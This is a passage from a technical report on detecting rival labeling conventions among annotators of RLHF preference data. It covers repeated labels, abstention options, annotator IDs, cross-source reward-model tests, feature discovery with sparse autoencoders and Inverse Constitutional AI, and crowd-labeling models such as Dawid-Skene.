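The middle column of percentages separates the pure cases. If everyone is equally unsure, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other (2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%), and τ is 0. If there are two firm camps, nobody contradicts themselves, and τ is 0.84. The bottom two rows both have a τ of 0.24, but only one of them has two groups that favor different responses. A positive τ therefore shows that annotators differ consistently, but not that they favor different responses.

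Measuring τ for a single pair takes an unrealistic number of labels. When τ and α are both 0.42 away from the developer's cutoffs, the paper's formula for a 95% guarantee requires about 870 repeats and 3,500 single labels on that one pair. The formula is cautious, but it is still more sensible to pool pairs from the same topic, which works because the relation also holds for averages. With 400 comparisons between people and 400 repeats on the same set of pairs, a gap between 42% and 30% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so it would be easy to detect.

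The method assumes that a person's two answers are related only through their settled view. Someone who remembers the pair will repeat the old answer, which makes noise look persistent, so the two answers should be collected some weeks apart. The order of the responses should also be randomized independently each time. An annotator with no preference who always clicks the left-hand response would look perfectly consistent if the order stayed the same, and perfectly inconsistent if it always flipped.

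Nobody has yet checked the method on people in this setting. The paper's experiments use synthetic data built from its own proofs. They sort simulated pairs into three categories: noise to average away, lasting disagreement to model, and forced choices to query. Single labels did little better than guessing. Repeats and abstentions each left two of the categories confused, but combining them recovered all three. These results confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about how annotators behave when they see a pair again.

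Anonymous labels also cannot show the cause of persistent disagreement. The paper lists values, evaluation rubrics, readings of the task and stylistic habits as possible sources. A developer looking for a rival convention is interested mainly in the rubrics and would need other evidence to rule out the rest.

### Letting annotators decline to choose

Filling in the last column of the table requires a different change to the form, which is adding an option to abstain. The share of people who abstain is a direct estimate of α, and it separates the bottom two rows, which repeats cannot do. Abstentions alone cannot separate the top two rows, since both show 0%, so the developer needs both abstentions and repeats.

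Forced choices distort labels more when annotators break ties unevenly. Suppose A always appears first, 40% of annotators have no preference and click the first response, and the other 60% are evenly split between A and B. A then gets 40% + 30% = 70% of the labels, so the labels do not determine even the average preference. With random ordering, annotators who have no preference and click the first response are equally likely to choose A or B.

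A single "no preference" button mixes two situations. The two responses may be equally good, or one may be more accurate and the other safer, with no rule for weighing accuracy against safety. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* shows that a single button gives only the combined total, while separate buttons for ties and for incomparable responses give the share of each. The incomparable cases are more interesting when searching for conventions, because they may mark gaps in the guidelines.

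Offering the option to abstain on repeated pairs as well shows whether the same people keep abstaining. If everyone abstains at random 60% of the time, 36% of people will abstain twice, compared with 60% if a fixed 60% of people have no view. For example, an annotator who judges only harm would have no grounds for choosing between two harmless recipes and would abstain both times, while an annotator who judges helpfulness would pick the clearer one. Consistent abstention can therefore reveal a convention on pairs where it never produces an opposite label.

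### Linking labels by annotator

When the labeling ended two years ago, it is impossible to ask people again, but an annotator ID on each label recovers much of the same information, even if nobody labeled a pair twice. Suppose two lock-picking pairs each have a 70–30 split in favor of complying. If the labels are noise, one person's answers to the two pairs match 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), the same rate as for two different people. If 70% of annotators always favor compliance and 30% never do, one person's answers always match, but two different people's answers still match 58% of the time.

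*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) uses such links to estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies across users. It first proves that no M-estimator (a method that fits a model by minimizing an average loss over the data) can reliably recover this variance from anonymous labels, however large the dataset. Almost all reward models are trained this way. The result extends the earlier point about stakes, because the same missing information also prevents a developer from ranking responses by their average reward.

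With linked labels, they train a model to predict the chance that one user gives a particular pair of answers to two comparisons. The comparisons in the training data can have different prompts. The researchers then apply the model to the same comparison twice. Let J₁ be the predicted chance that a user picks A both times and J₂ the chance that they pick A and then B. The variance of the reward gap is approximately

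V = (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(average gap)²

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The numerator is the variance across users in the chance of picking A, which equals τ/4. For the bottom row of the table, J₁ is 0.55 and J₁ + J₂ is 0.70, so the numerator is 0.55 − 0.49 = 0.06. The average gap is 1.05, where the slope is 0.19, and V comes to about 1.6. The true variance is 1.3, so the approximation is usable but not exact. It breaks down for annotators who never waver, because a Bradley-Terry model can represent certainty only with an infinite gap. For two firm conventions, τ is the better measure.

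Shirali and colleagues tested a correction based on V in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 possible responses and three types of user. Standard training favored responses halfway between the types, while the corrected version favored those with the highest average reward. A developer using the correction would depend heavily on the model of joint answers, which has to learn from different pairs how a person would answer if they saw one pair twice. The model may get this wrong on a rare topic with only a few labels per person.

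### Recovering two groups without IDs

An experiment in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict this. It simulated two people comparing coffees at different temperatures. One likes iced coffee and supplies two fifths of the labels, and the other likes it hot. A model that assumed a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither wants. Fitting a mixture of two annotators, each following the Bradley-Terry rule, recovered both tastes from labels with no annotator IDs.

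The mixture's result does not contradict the impossibility proofs, because the mixture was given the right number of annotators and the right rule for how they choose, and the labels contained neither. The setting was also favorable. Temperature is a single number, so the model could combine evidence from many comparisons of similar coffees, and the two tastes were not mirror images of each other, so they did not cancel out.

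The same approach failed when Dumoulin and colleagues applied it to language, using 32,768 comparisons from two simulated annotators, one who preferred short sentences and one who preferred long ones. They call discovering annotator groups without supervision a difficult open problem, and suggest recording annotator IDs, or traits such as age and location if these predict a person's preferences. Fitting a mixture, such as the heads in MiCRo, to an anonymous pool can therefore suggest that two conventions exist, but the reliability of that result depends on the mixture's assumptions.

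### Rating responses against fixed thresholds

DPL has an identification problem of its own, since pairwise labels leave the level and scale of its means and spreads undetermined. Fang and colleagues remove it with two yes-or-no labels per response, which they call anchors: whether the response clears a low quality threshold, and whether it clears a high one. (These are unrelated to an anchor set.) Put the thresholds at 0 and 1. If a response clears the low one with probability q₁ and the high one with probability q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the matching points on the standard normal distribution, then

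s = (1 − 0) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = 0 + s × z₁

where μ and s are the response's mean and spread, as in DPL. A response that clears the thresholds 84% and 50% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean is 1 and its spread is 1. One that clears them 60% and 40% of the time has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of about 2. Because every response faces the same thresholds, spreads and r² become comparable across prompts.

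The anchors raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the RewardBench test from 78.7% to between 79.9% and 83.8%, depending on who supplied them. The model was trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset with several annotators per pair. In tests with a smaller model, using half the anchor labels helped nearly as much as using all of them. But the anchors came from an existing reward model or from AI judges, so some of the gain may come from a strong judge's opinion of each response rather than from the better-defined spread.

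That choice matters even more for detecting conventions. A single AI judge applies one convention, so its thresholds cannot show how the people in the pool differ. The ratings should therefore come from the annotators who compared the pairs. Even then, people may rate by a different rule from the one they use to compare, as *Peering Through Preferences* found, and a wide spread between annotators can still be noise.

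### What to collect

The developer can record the first four items below for every label and collect the rest on a sample.

| Item | What it makes detectable | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous annotator ID on each individual label, before any majority vote | Lasting differences between people, and groups who answer alike | Whether a difference is taste or a convention |
| Source, guideline version, exact question and date | Changes of rule between vendors, versions or periods | Tacit rules that nobody wrote down |
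| Order of the responses on screen, drawn at random | Habits such as clicking the first response | Why the annotator had no preference |
| How prompts reached annotators, with some prompts shared at random across sources | Opposite labels on the same material | Conflicts on topics outside the shared prompts |
| Repeat labels from the same person, weeks apart | Persistent disagreement, as opposed to random variation | The cause of the persistence |
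| Separate options for "equally good" and "cannot compare" | Forced choices, and gaps in the guidelines | Whether people use the options to save effort |
| Best-of-three choices | Opposed groups that cancel out in pairs | Small groups, unless the sample is large |
| Two-threshold ratings from the same annotators | Spreads that are comparable across prompts | Whether a wide spread is noise or conflict |

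Annotator IDs and guideline versions should come first, because recording them takes little effort during labeling and they are often impossible to reconstruct later. The next priority is to have the same annotators relabel a few hundred pairs, with an option to abstain, from the topics where the first screen found contradictions. If the original annotators have left, new ones cannot replace them in this test, because their repeated answers would show only their own consistency under the guidelines they received, and the original annotators may have followed a different rule.

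## Comparing sources when the origin of labels is known

A developer whose labels still carry source tags can compare the sources directly, without inferring hidden groups from a merged file. Training a reward model on each source and testing it on the others shows where the sources contradict each other. Regressing each source's labels on features of the responses shows which features are involved in the contradiction. Neither comparison proves that the annotators followed different rules, because sources usually differ in their prompts and responses as well.

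### Training on one source and testing on another

For the transfer test, the developer splits each source into training and test prompts, trains one reward model per source from the same base model and with the same number of pairs, and tests every model on every source. With three sources, this produces nine accuracies. The within-source accuracies are the reference values, because careless labels lower accuracy even when a model is trained and tested on the same source.

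Suppose the models for two vendors each reach 75% on their own vendor's test pairs and 62.5% on the other's. Unfamiliar prompts or sloppier labels could both explain a drop of 12.5 points. The developer then splits the test pairs by whether exactly one response is a refusal. A quarter of the pairs are of this kind, and accuracy on the remaining three quarters is still 75%. The accuracy x on the refusal pairs follows from

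0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × x = 62.5%

which gives x = 25%. A model that had learned nothing about refusals would get 50% on those pairs and 68.75% overall. These models do worse, and reversing all their predictions about refusals would bring them back to 75%.

Random errors cannot produce such a result. If a model picks the response favored by the test annotators' rule with probability a, and a share ε of the test labels are slips, the measured accuracy is

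a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

As long as ε is below one half, measured accuracy is above 50% whenever a is. Errors in the training labels don't reverse predictions either. When Shen and colleagues randomly flipped labels in four public datasets, the predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. The formula also shows that a measured accuracy of 25% can mean complete opposition. If a quarter of the test labels are errors, a model that follows the test annotators' rule perfectly scores 75%, and one that follows the opposite rule scores 25%.

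If refusals made up only 6% of the pairs, the same reversal would leave cross-source accuracy at 72%, so the breakdown by topic matters more than the total. With 100 refusal pairs, guessing gives 50% accuracy with a standard error of 5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain 25%. But a model that guesses on 50 topics will look significantly worse than chance on two or three of them, so any reversal needs checking on new pairs.

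HH-RLHF is an extreme case. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models from two families of small language models on its helpfulness portion, its harmlessness portion or both. These are average accuracies on tests from RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%:

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
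| Refuse a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Refuse an offensive request | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Answer a request that only sounds unsafe | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, easy) | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |

The first three rows show the reversal in both directions, but the bottom row is harder to interpret. The harmlessness-only models picked the worse answer to ordinary instructions 82% of the time, but no red-teamer judged those pairs. The models' training data contained few ordinary requests, so they may have carried over a pattern learned from other prompts, such as favoring the less forthcoming reply. The same pattern could explain why they did better than the helpfulness-only models on adversarial pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive (64–74% against 21–41%). An accuracy below 50% shows that two reward models disagree, but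 it is good evidence about the annotators only on topics that both sources cover, and the two portions of HH-RLHF share almost none.

### Testing for a change of sign

To find out what the sources disagree about, the developer describes each pair by a few features and fits a logistic regression with an adjustment for each source s:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + Σ (β_j + δ_js) × z_j + γ_s × ℓ)

Here z_j is the amount of feature j in response A minus the amount in response B, and ℓ is the difference in length. The coefficient β_j is the effect of feature j in a reference source, and δ_js is how much the effect in source s differs from β_j. The intercept α accounts for any tendency to choose the first response.

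In an example with a single feature, refusal, z is 1 if only A refuses and −1 if only B does. Annotators prefer the refusal in 70% of 400 such pairs from one vendor and 30% of 400 from another. If we ignore length, the coefficients are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and −0.85, so δ is −1.7, with a standard error of about 0.15. A regression without source adjustments would give a coefficient of zero, which would suggest that annotators don't care about refusals.

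A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the adjustments improve the fit by more than chance would. The developer fits the model with and without them, doubles the difference in log-likelihood and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per adjustment. In this example the statistic is 132, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used the same test with demographic groups in place of sources. They found that annotators' reactions to cultural or spiritual reflections in the Community Alignment dataset varied with the annotators' politics.

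A significant adjustment is not enough to show that two sources use incompatible conventions, because noise alone can change the size of a coefficient. If 20% of the first vendor's labels were flipped at random, refusals would win 62% of pairs instead of 70%, and the coefficient would shrink from 0.85 to 0.49. Collection rules can also change its size. Bai and colleagues let workers rate the strength of each preference and left out comparisons with the weakest rating, so effects in HH-RLHF may look larger than in a dataset that kept those comparisons. Neither kind of difference reverses a coefficient's sign, so the developer should look for features whose confidence intervals lie wholly above zero in one source and wholly below it in another.

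### Discovering features with a sparse autoencoder

The regression can only test features that somebody has thought of. Movva and colleagues developed a method, abbreviated WIMHF, that finds them automatically. It starts with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For each pair, the researchers subtract the embedding of response B from that of response A and train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the difference from a small set of directions:

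e_A − e_B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

The autoencoder learns 32 directions d_j per dataset, but on average only four of the values z_j are nonzero for each pair. This restriction encourages each direction to represent one recognizable difference, such as the use of emojis. z_j is positive when response A has more of the feature and negative when response B does. This stage doesn't use the labels, so the features show what a dataset can measure, regardless of what the annotators preferred.

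To name each feature, a language model then reads five pairs with high values of that feature and describes how the responses differ. The researchers repeat this with different examples to get five candidate descriptions. Another language model applies each description to 300 other pairs, marking which response fits it better. The researchers keep the description whose marks correlate best with z_j and drop the feature if the correlation is not significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test, compared with 4.9 when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of summarizing data.

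The researchers first use the labels in the last step, where they fit a logistic regression for each feature and control for the difference in length. Without that control, short refusals could seem unpopular because annotators like long answers. The researchers report each effect as the change in predicted win rate when a response has more of the feature than an equally long alternative.

The researchers validated the features in three ways. First, they measured how well the features predicted preferences, using AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The features averaged 0.672 across five datasets, against 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model, achieving about 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Second, they compared the features with reasons that Community Alignment annotators had written for 5,000 choices. At least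 one of a pair's four active features matched the stated reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. Third, three outside researchers rated 47 predictive features. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer.

The features did worse than average on HH-RLHF, capturing only 30% of the reward model's improvement, compared with 93% on LMArena (the later name of Chatbot Arena). This may be partly because the features describe responses without regard to the prompt, and a refusal can be right for one request and wrong for another. Adding interactions between prompt and response to a simpler embedding model raised its AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture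 correctness. A developer using these features could therefore miss a convention that depends on the prompt, or one about how much weight to give accuracy.

### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and found effects on tone and refusals. The datasets include PRISM, which collects the judgments of 1,396 people from varied backgrounds, often on controversial topics, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

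| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Deflects or expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |
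| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |

Because each dataset has its own autoencoder, the features do not correspond exactly. To compare the datasets more fairly, the researchers chose 12 general features and had a language model mark them on 10,000 pairs from each. Several effects changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters favored an informal tone, but in PRISM its effect was negative and the largest of all. Reddit users liked a critical stance that emphasizes harms, while Community Alignment annotators disliked it.

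Plain refusal was not among the 12 features, so the contrast over refusals relies on features learned separately. The researchers looked at the LMArena pairs with the highest values and found mostly justified refusals of toxic requests, paired with replies that complied. This matters because HH-RLHF annotators would also have voted against refusals of innocent requests. LMArena voters overwhelmingly chose the replies that complied, and reversing the labels on such pairs made a reward model safer. The dislike of responses that avoid sexual content also persisted after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. These checks make it likely that LMArena has a more permissive convention, at least for the requests its users send.

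HH-RLHF annotators apparently disliked both compliance with violent requests and deflection, as one would expect from a file that combines a helpfulness portion with a red-teaming portion. Analyzing the two together can hide an effect that has opposite signs in each. Suppose direct answers gain 10 points in the helpfulness portion, which supplies 73% of the pairs, and lose 27 points in the rest. The average effect is 0.73 × 10 − 0.27 × 27, or almost zero. Developers should split the data by the finest tags they have, such as guideline version or task, before they compare whole datasets.

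### Describing each source in words

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) derives explanations from labels more directly. A language model reads pairs with their labels and proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm clusters similar principles and keeps one from each cluster. The language model then applies each of these to the pairs, answering "first", "second" or "not relevant", and the algorithm ranks the principles by the number of labels they match minus the number they contradict. The top few form a "constitution", which another model can use to label new pairs.

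To compare sources, the developer tests the same principles on each. If a principle matches fewer than half of the relevant labels in a source, annotators there tended to choose against it. Findeis and colleagues found that preferring the response that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" matched 58.0% of the relevant labels in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. The principle was relevant to about 3,460 pairs in PRISM and 520 in Chatbot Arena, so both figures are more than four standard errors from 50%. It matched 50.0% on AlpacaEval, but it was relevant to only about 14 pairs there, so that figure is almost uninformative.

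The judge has to apply a principle even when it conflicts with the judge's default preferences. When the researchers reversed every label in AlpacaEval, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions. Both models are old, but the test is still worth running on any new judge, because if a judge doesn't apply a convention that conflicts with its defaults, labels that follow that convention will look like noise.

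Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the ten strongest WIMHF features and the ten strongest principles from each dataset. In their regressions, 43 of the 50 features and 28 of the 50 principles were significant predictors. With both sets in the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad principles and did not identify the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals. But it contributed more than WIMHF on PKU-SafeRLHF, so a developer with enough budget could run both.

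Source tags are useful because an algorithm may fail to sort the pairs by principle without them. An MIT thesis by Kostolansky (2024), also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried this kind of sorting on 10,000 HH-RLHF pairs, half relabeled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Kostolansky embedded each pair together with its label, grouped the embeddings into 2 or 20 clusters, and checked which principle had produced the labels in each cluster. Nearly every cluster was split about evenly between the two. The clusters followed topics, since two pairs about lock-picking resemble each other whichever principle picked the winner. The two principles also often chose the same response, and sometimes one of them didn't apply, so many labels gave no evidence of which principle had produced them.

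### Separating a changed rule from changed material

A clear change of sign between sources may not mean that their annotators hold opposing values. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. But 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so Movva and colleagues doubt that they were hostile to environmentalism. The topic was usually irrelevant to the user's request. In one example, a user wanted stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying secondhand for environmental reasons.

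Suppose annotators at two vendors follow exactly the same rule, under which the greener response wins 80% of the time on environmental prompts and 30% on all others. Vendor 1 has 5% environmental prompts and vendor 2 has 60%:

| | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental prompts | 80% | 80% |
| Other prompts | 30% | 30% |
| All prompts | 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 30% = 32.5% | 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 30% = 60% |

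The coefficient changes sign even though everyone applies the same standard. This could easily happen in real datasets. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes. Humor was a distinctive reason in arts and humanities conversations but almost absent in computer science ones. A vendor that collects mostly coding questions could therefore seem to have a rule against humor.

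Labels also depend on which responses are being compared. The same annotator might prefer a refusal to bomb-making instructions but reject it in favor of a careful safety explanation. PRISM draws its replies from 21 language models, which often differ in whether they engage with a question. In Community Alignment, one model writes four replies meant to express different values, so the differences are mainly in content. Shen and colleagues found that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair tend to be much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, another public dataset.

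The labeling rule can change the conversations being labeled. Bai and colleagues point out that in HH-RLHF, the workers' choices steered the conversations, so helpfulness conversations became more useful as they went on and red-team conversations became more harmful. Comparing only the opening turns removes this effect, but the opening requests still differ between the two sets.

Matching reduces the problem. The developer groups pairs from both sources by the kind of request and the kind of contrast, keeping lengths similar within each group. One group might contain requests about lock-picking where one reply refuses and the other gives full instructions. The developer computes the win rate of refusals in each group and source, then averages the differences between sources, using the same group weights for both. In the sustainability example, both sources have win rates of 80% in one group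 and 30% in the other, so the apparent conflict disappears. If refusals won 70% at one vendor and 30% at the other within the same group, a different convention would be more plausible. But matching only removes differences that the developer has thought to measure, and it requires similar pairs in both sources. The two portions of HH-RLHF would have few such pairs to compare.

Having both groups of annotators label the same pairs solves both problems. The developer draws pairs from each source, some inside the suspected conflict region and some outside, and gives them to both groups with their original guidelines and a random response order. The prompts and responses are now identical, so they cannot cause a difference between the groups. Suppose 200 of the shared pairs contrast a refusal with a compliant reply, with these results:

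| | Group 2 picks the refusal | Group 2 picks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 picks the refusal | 42 | 98 |
| Group 1 picks compliance | 18 | 42 |

McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which the groups differ. If both groups were equally likely to favor refusals, the two counts, 98 and 18, should be about equal. The difference divided by its standard error is (98 − 18) / √(98 + 18) = 7.4, far more than chance would produce. A careless group could also create an imbalance by making mistakes on pairs where the shared rule nearly always favors refusal. But mistakes would pull its rate of choosing refusals down toward 50%, and group 2's rate is 30%. The pairs outside the suspected region provide a further check. If the groups differ only over refusals, they should agree about recipes as often as two members of the same group do.

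A reward model can help explain a low agreement rate, such as the 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues report that the largest reward model, although trained on crowdworker labels, agreed with the researchers on the same pairs slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Training averages out random mistakes but would reproduce a different convention that the crowdworkers shared. The result therefore suggests that random mistakes caused some of the disagreement, although the margin was small and the researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

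All of these tests treat a source as a single group. If groups of annotators within one vendor follow opposite conventions, their labels can still cancel out and look like noise. The developer has to compare individual annotators to find these groups.

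## Grouping annotators who share a standard

If each label carries an annotator ID, a developer can estimate how each person labels without an answer key. The classic method assumes that every pair has one true label and treats any other label as an error. When the pool contains two labeling conventions, the method therefore treats the larger group as correct and the smaller one as unreliable. Estimating each annotator's accuracy separately by topic reveals this mistake, and giving each group of annotators its own reward function avoids it. However, the groups may reflect topics instead of labeling standards.

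### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were concerned with patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer may be unavailable. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix. For preference labels, the entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that annotator j gives label k when the true label is t, with t and k each either A or B. If π_t is the share of pairs whose true label is t, the likelihood of all the labels is

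L = Π_i [ Σ_t π_t × Π_j C_j(t, y_ij) ]

Here y_ij is the label that annotator j gave pair i, and the inner product covers only the annotators who labeled that pair. Multiplying the probabilities of their labels assumes that annotators err independently given the true label.

The true labels and the confusion matrices are both unknown, and each would be easy to estimate from the other. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm therefore alternates between them. The E-step calculates the probability that pair i has true label t, given the current matrices:

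γ_i(t) = π_t × Π_j C_j(t, y_ij) / Σ_u [ π_u × Π_j C_j(u, y_ij) ]

The M-step treats these probabilities as fractional counts and updates the rest:

C_j(t, k) = (sum of γ_i(t) over pairs that j labeled k) / (sum of γ_i(t) over all pairs that j labeled)

π_t = average of γ_i(t) over all pairs

No round can lower the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". It can still converge to a local maximum instead of the global one.

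Suppose three annotators label six pairs, and in every pair A is the reply that complies and B is the refusal. (If the labels A and B were assigned at random, the two rows of a confusion matrix could differ only because of habits such as clicking the first response.) For each pair, γ(A) starts as the share of the three votes that went to A.

| Pair | Ada | Ben | Cleo | γ(A) at the start | γ(A) after one round |
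|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 2 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 | B | B | B | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 5 | B | B | A | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 6 | B | A | B | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The starting values sum to 3, so π_A is 3/6 = 0.5. Ada chose A on pairs 1 to 3, whose values sum to 2.33, so her probability of answering A when A is true is 2.33/3 = 78%. Ben's is 89% and Cleo's is 44%. When B is true, the probabilities of answering B are 78% for Ada, 56% for Ben and 78% for Cleo.

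For pair 2, labeled A, A and B, the E-step compares

0.5 × 0.78 × 0.89 × 0.56 = 0.19 if A is true

0.5 × 0.22 × 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.04 if B is true

which gives A a probability of 83%, up from 67%. The next M-step raises Ada's 78% to 86% and lowers Cleo's 44% to 34%. Ada usually sides with the majority and gains influence, while Cleo loses it. Cleo may be careless or may have a stricter view of what a chatbot should help with, and the algorithm handles both cases in the same way.

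*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (Liu and Wang, 2019) points out that taking logarithms turns the E-step into a weighted vote. If an annotator is right with probability p whichever label is true, their vote has weight ln(p / (1 − p)). That is 2.2 for someone who is 90% accurate and zero for someone who guesses. Below 50% accuracy the weight is negative, so a vote for A counts as evidence for B.

The model is still in use. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied it to MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, with ties as a third label. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on the estimated true labels, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 38.3%, up from 35.6% with ordinary majority labels. But the share of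 pairs classed as ties also rose, from 12% to 29%, and they removed ties before training. If two similarly reliable groups of annotators disagree about a pair, it could easily be classed as a tie and removed, so the discarded pairs are the first place to look for a rival convention.

### GLAD and Crowd-BT

Some disagreement comes from hard questions and not from bad annotators. The GLAD model, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, developed for labeling images, adds a difficulty for each item:

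P(annotator j labels pair i correctly) = σ(a_j × b_i)

The skill a_j is zero for someone who guesses and negative for someone who tends to give the wrong answer. The ease b_i is always positive. An annotator with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time on a pair with an ease of 1, but only 55% of the time on a pair with an ease of 0.1.

GLAD can fit a conflict region as a set of hard pairs, because low ease also explains an even split in the labels. It also cannot represent an annotator who is reliable on recipes but usually picks the wrong response on refusals. A pair's ease, b_i, is never negative, so under the model anyone with positive skill must be right more than half the time on every pair.

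Crowd-BT, from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adapts the idea to comparisons. It replaces the true label of each pair with one score s per response and gives each annotator a reliability q_j:

P(j picks A over B) = q_j × σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − q_j) × σ(s_B − s_A)

Crowd-BT is the single reward head with an error rate from the first screen, except that each annotator j has their own error rate, 1 − q_j. If A scores 2 points higher than B, an annotator with q = 0.9 picks A 80% of the time, one with q = 0.5 picks A half the time, and one with q = 0.1 picks A 20% of the time. Crowd-BT can therefore identify someone who reverses everything, such as a worker who misread which response to pick. But each annotator has only one q for all topics, and the scores still describe a single ranking.

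### Where a single truth misleads

Suppose an annotator's labels match the estimated truth 90% of the time on four fifths of the pairs, but follow the opposite rule on the remaining fifth and match only 10% of the time there. Their overall accuracy is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

which looks like ordinary carelessness. A developer who drops everyone below 75% would remove this person and, with them, evidence of the second convention.

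The low score also affects the estimated labels. Suppose five people label a pair in the conflict region: three from the smaller camp, with an estimated accuracy of 74%, and two from the larger camp, with 90%. The smaller camp's votes have a weight of 1.05 each, or 3.1 in total, and the larger camp's have 2.2 each, or 4.4 in total. Dawid-Skene therefore assigns odds of 3.5 to 1 in favor of the larger camp's label. A simple majority vote would have chosen the smaller camp's label. The results differ because Dawid-Skene weights each vote by how that person labeled other pairs.

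In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) measured this effect on simulated data. They assigned 150 annotators to a majority group of about 80% and a minority group of about 20%, and collected five labels for each of 500 items. The groups held opposite opinions on some items. Majority voting, Dawid-Skene and three related methods consistently recovered the majority's opinions well, but their accuracy on the minority's opinions fell as the share of items the groups disagreed on grew.

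Collecting more labels per item does not solve the problem. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to two versions of DICES, a set of safety ratings. One version had 104 to 123 raters per item, and almost every rater rated every item. In both versions, inferring a single true label for each item conflicted with the goal of training a classifier to predict the distribution of ratings. The paper does not consider this a failure of the algorithm, because its purpose is to recover a single answer.

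Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, warned that a single gold standard can underrate workers just because they hold a reasonable minority view. They instead judge workers by how many others tend to answer as they do, so someone in a sizable minority can still count as reliable. But if only two or three annotators follow a rule, their work would still look poor.

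### Confusion matrices by region

A developer can keep the Dawid-Skene idea and estimate a separate confusion matrix for each region of the data. These three annotators all have an overall accuracy of 74%:

| Annotator | All pairs | Ordinary requests (80% of pairs) | Refusals (20% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless everywhere | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Guesses about refusals | 74% | 80% | 50% |
| Follows the opposite rule on refusals | 74% | 90% | 10% |

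Only the bottom row shows a reversal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that an annotator may be very reliable on some types of prompt and much less reliable on others. A model that lets reliability vary must also let it fall below chance, or it will treat the annotator in the bottom row as guessing at random.

The developer should choose the regions without using the annotator's own disagreements. If a region is defined as the pairs on which Cleo departed from the consensus, Cleo's accuracy there will be zero by construction. Better candidates are the topics on which reward heads reversed each other in the first screen, or the features whose effects changed sign between sources. *Uncovering the Latent Structures of Crowd Labeling* instead treats the classes of items as unknown and assumes that workers behave differently in each.

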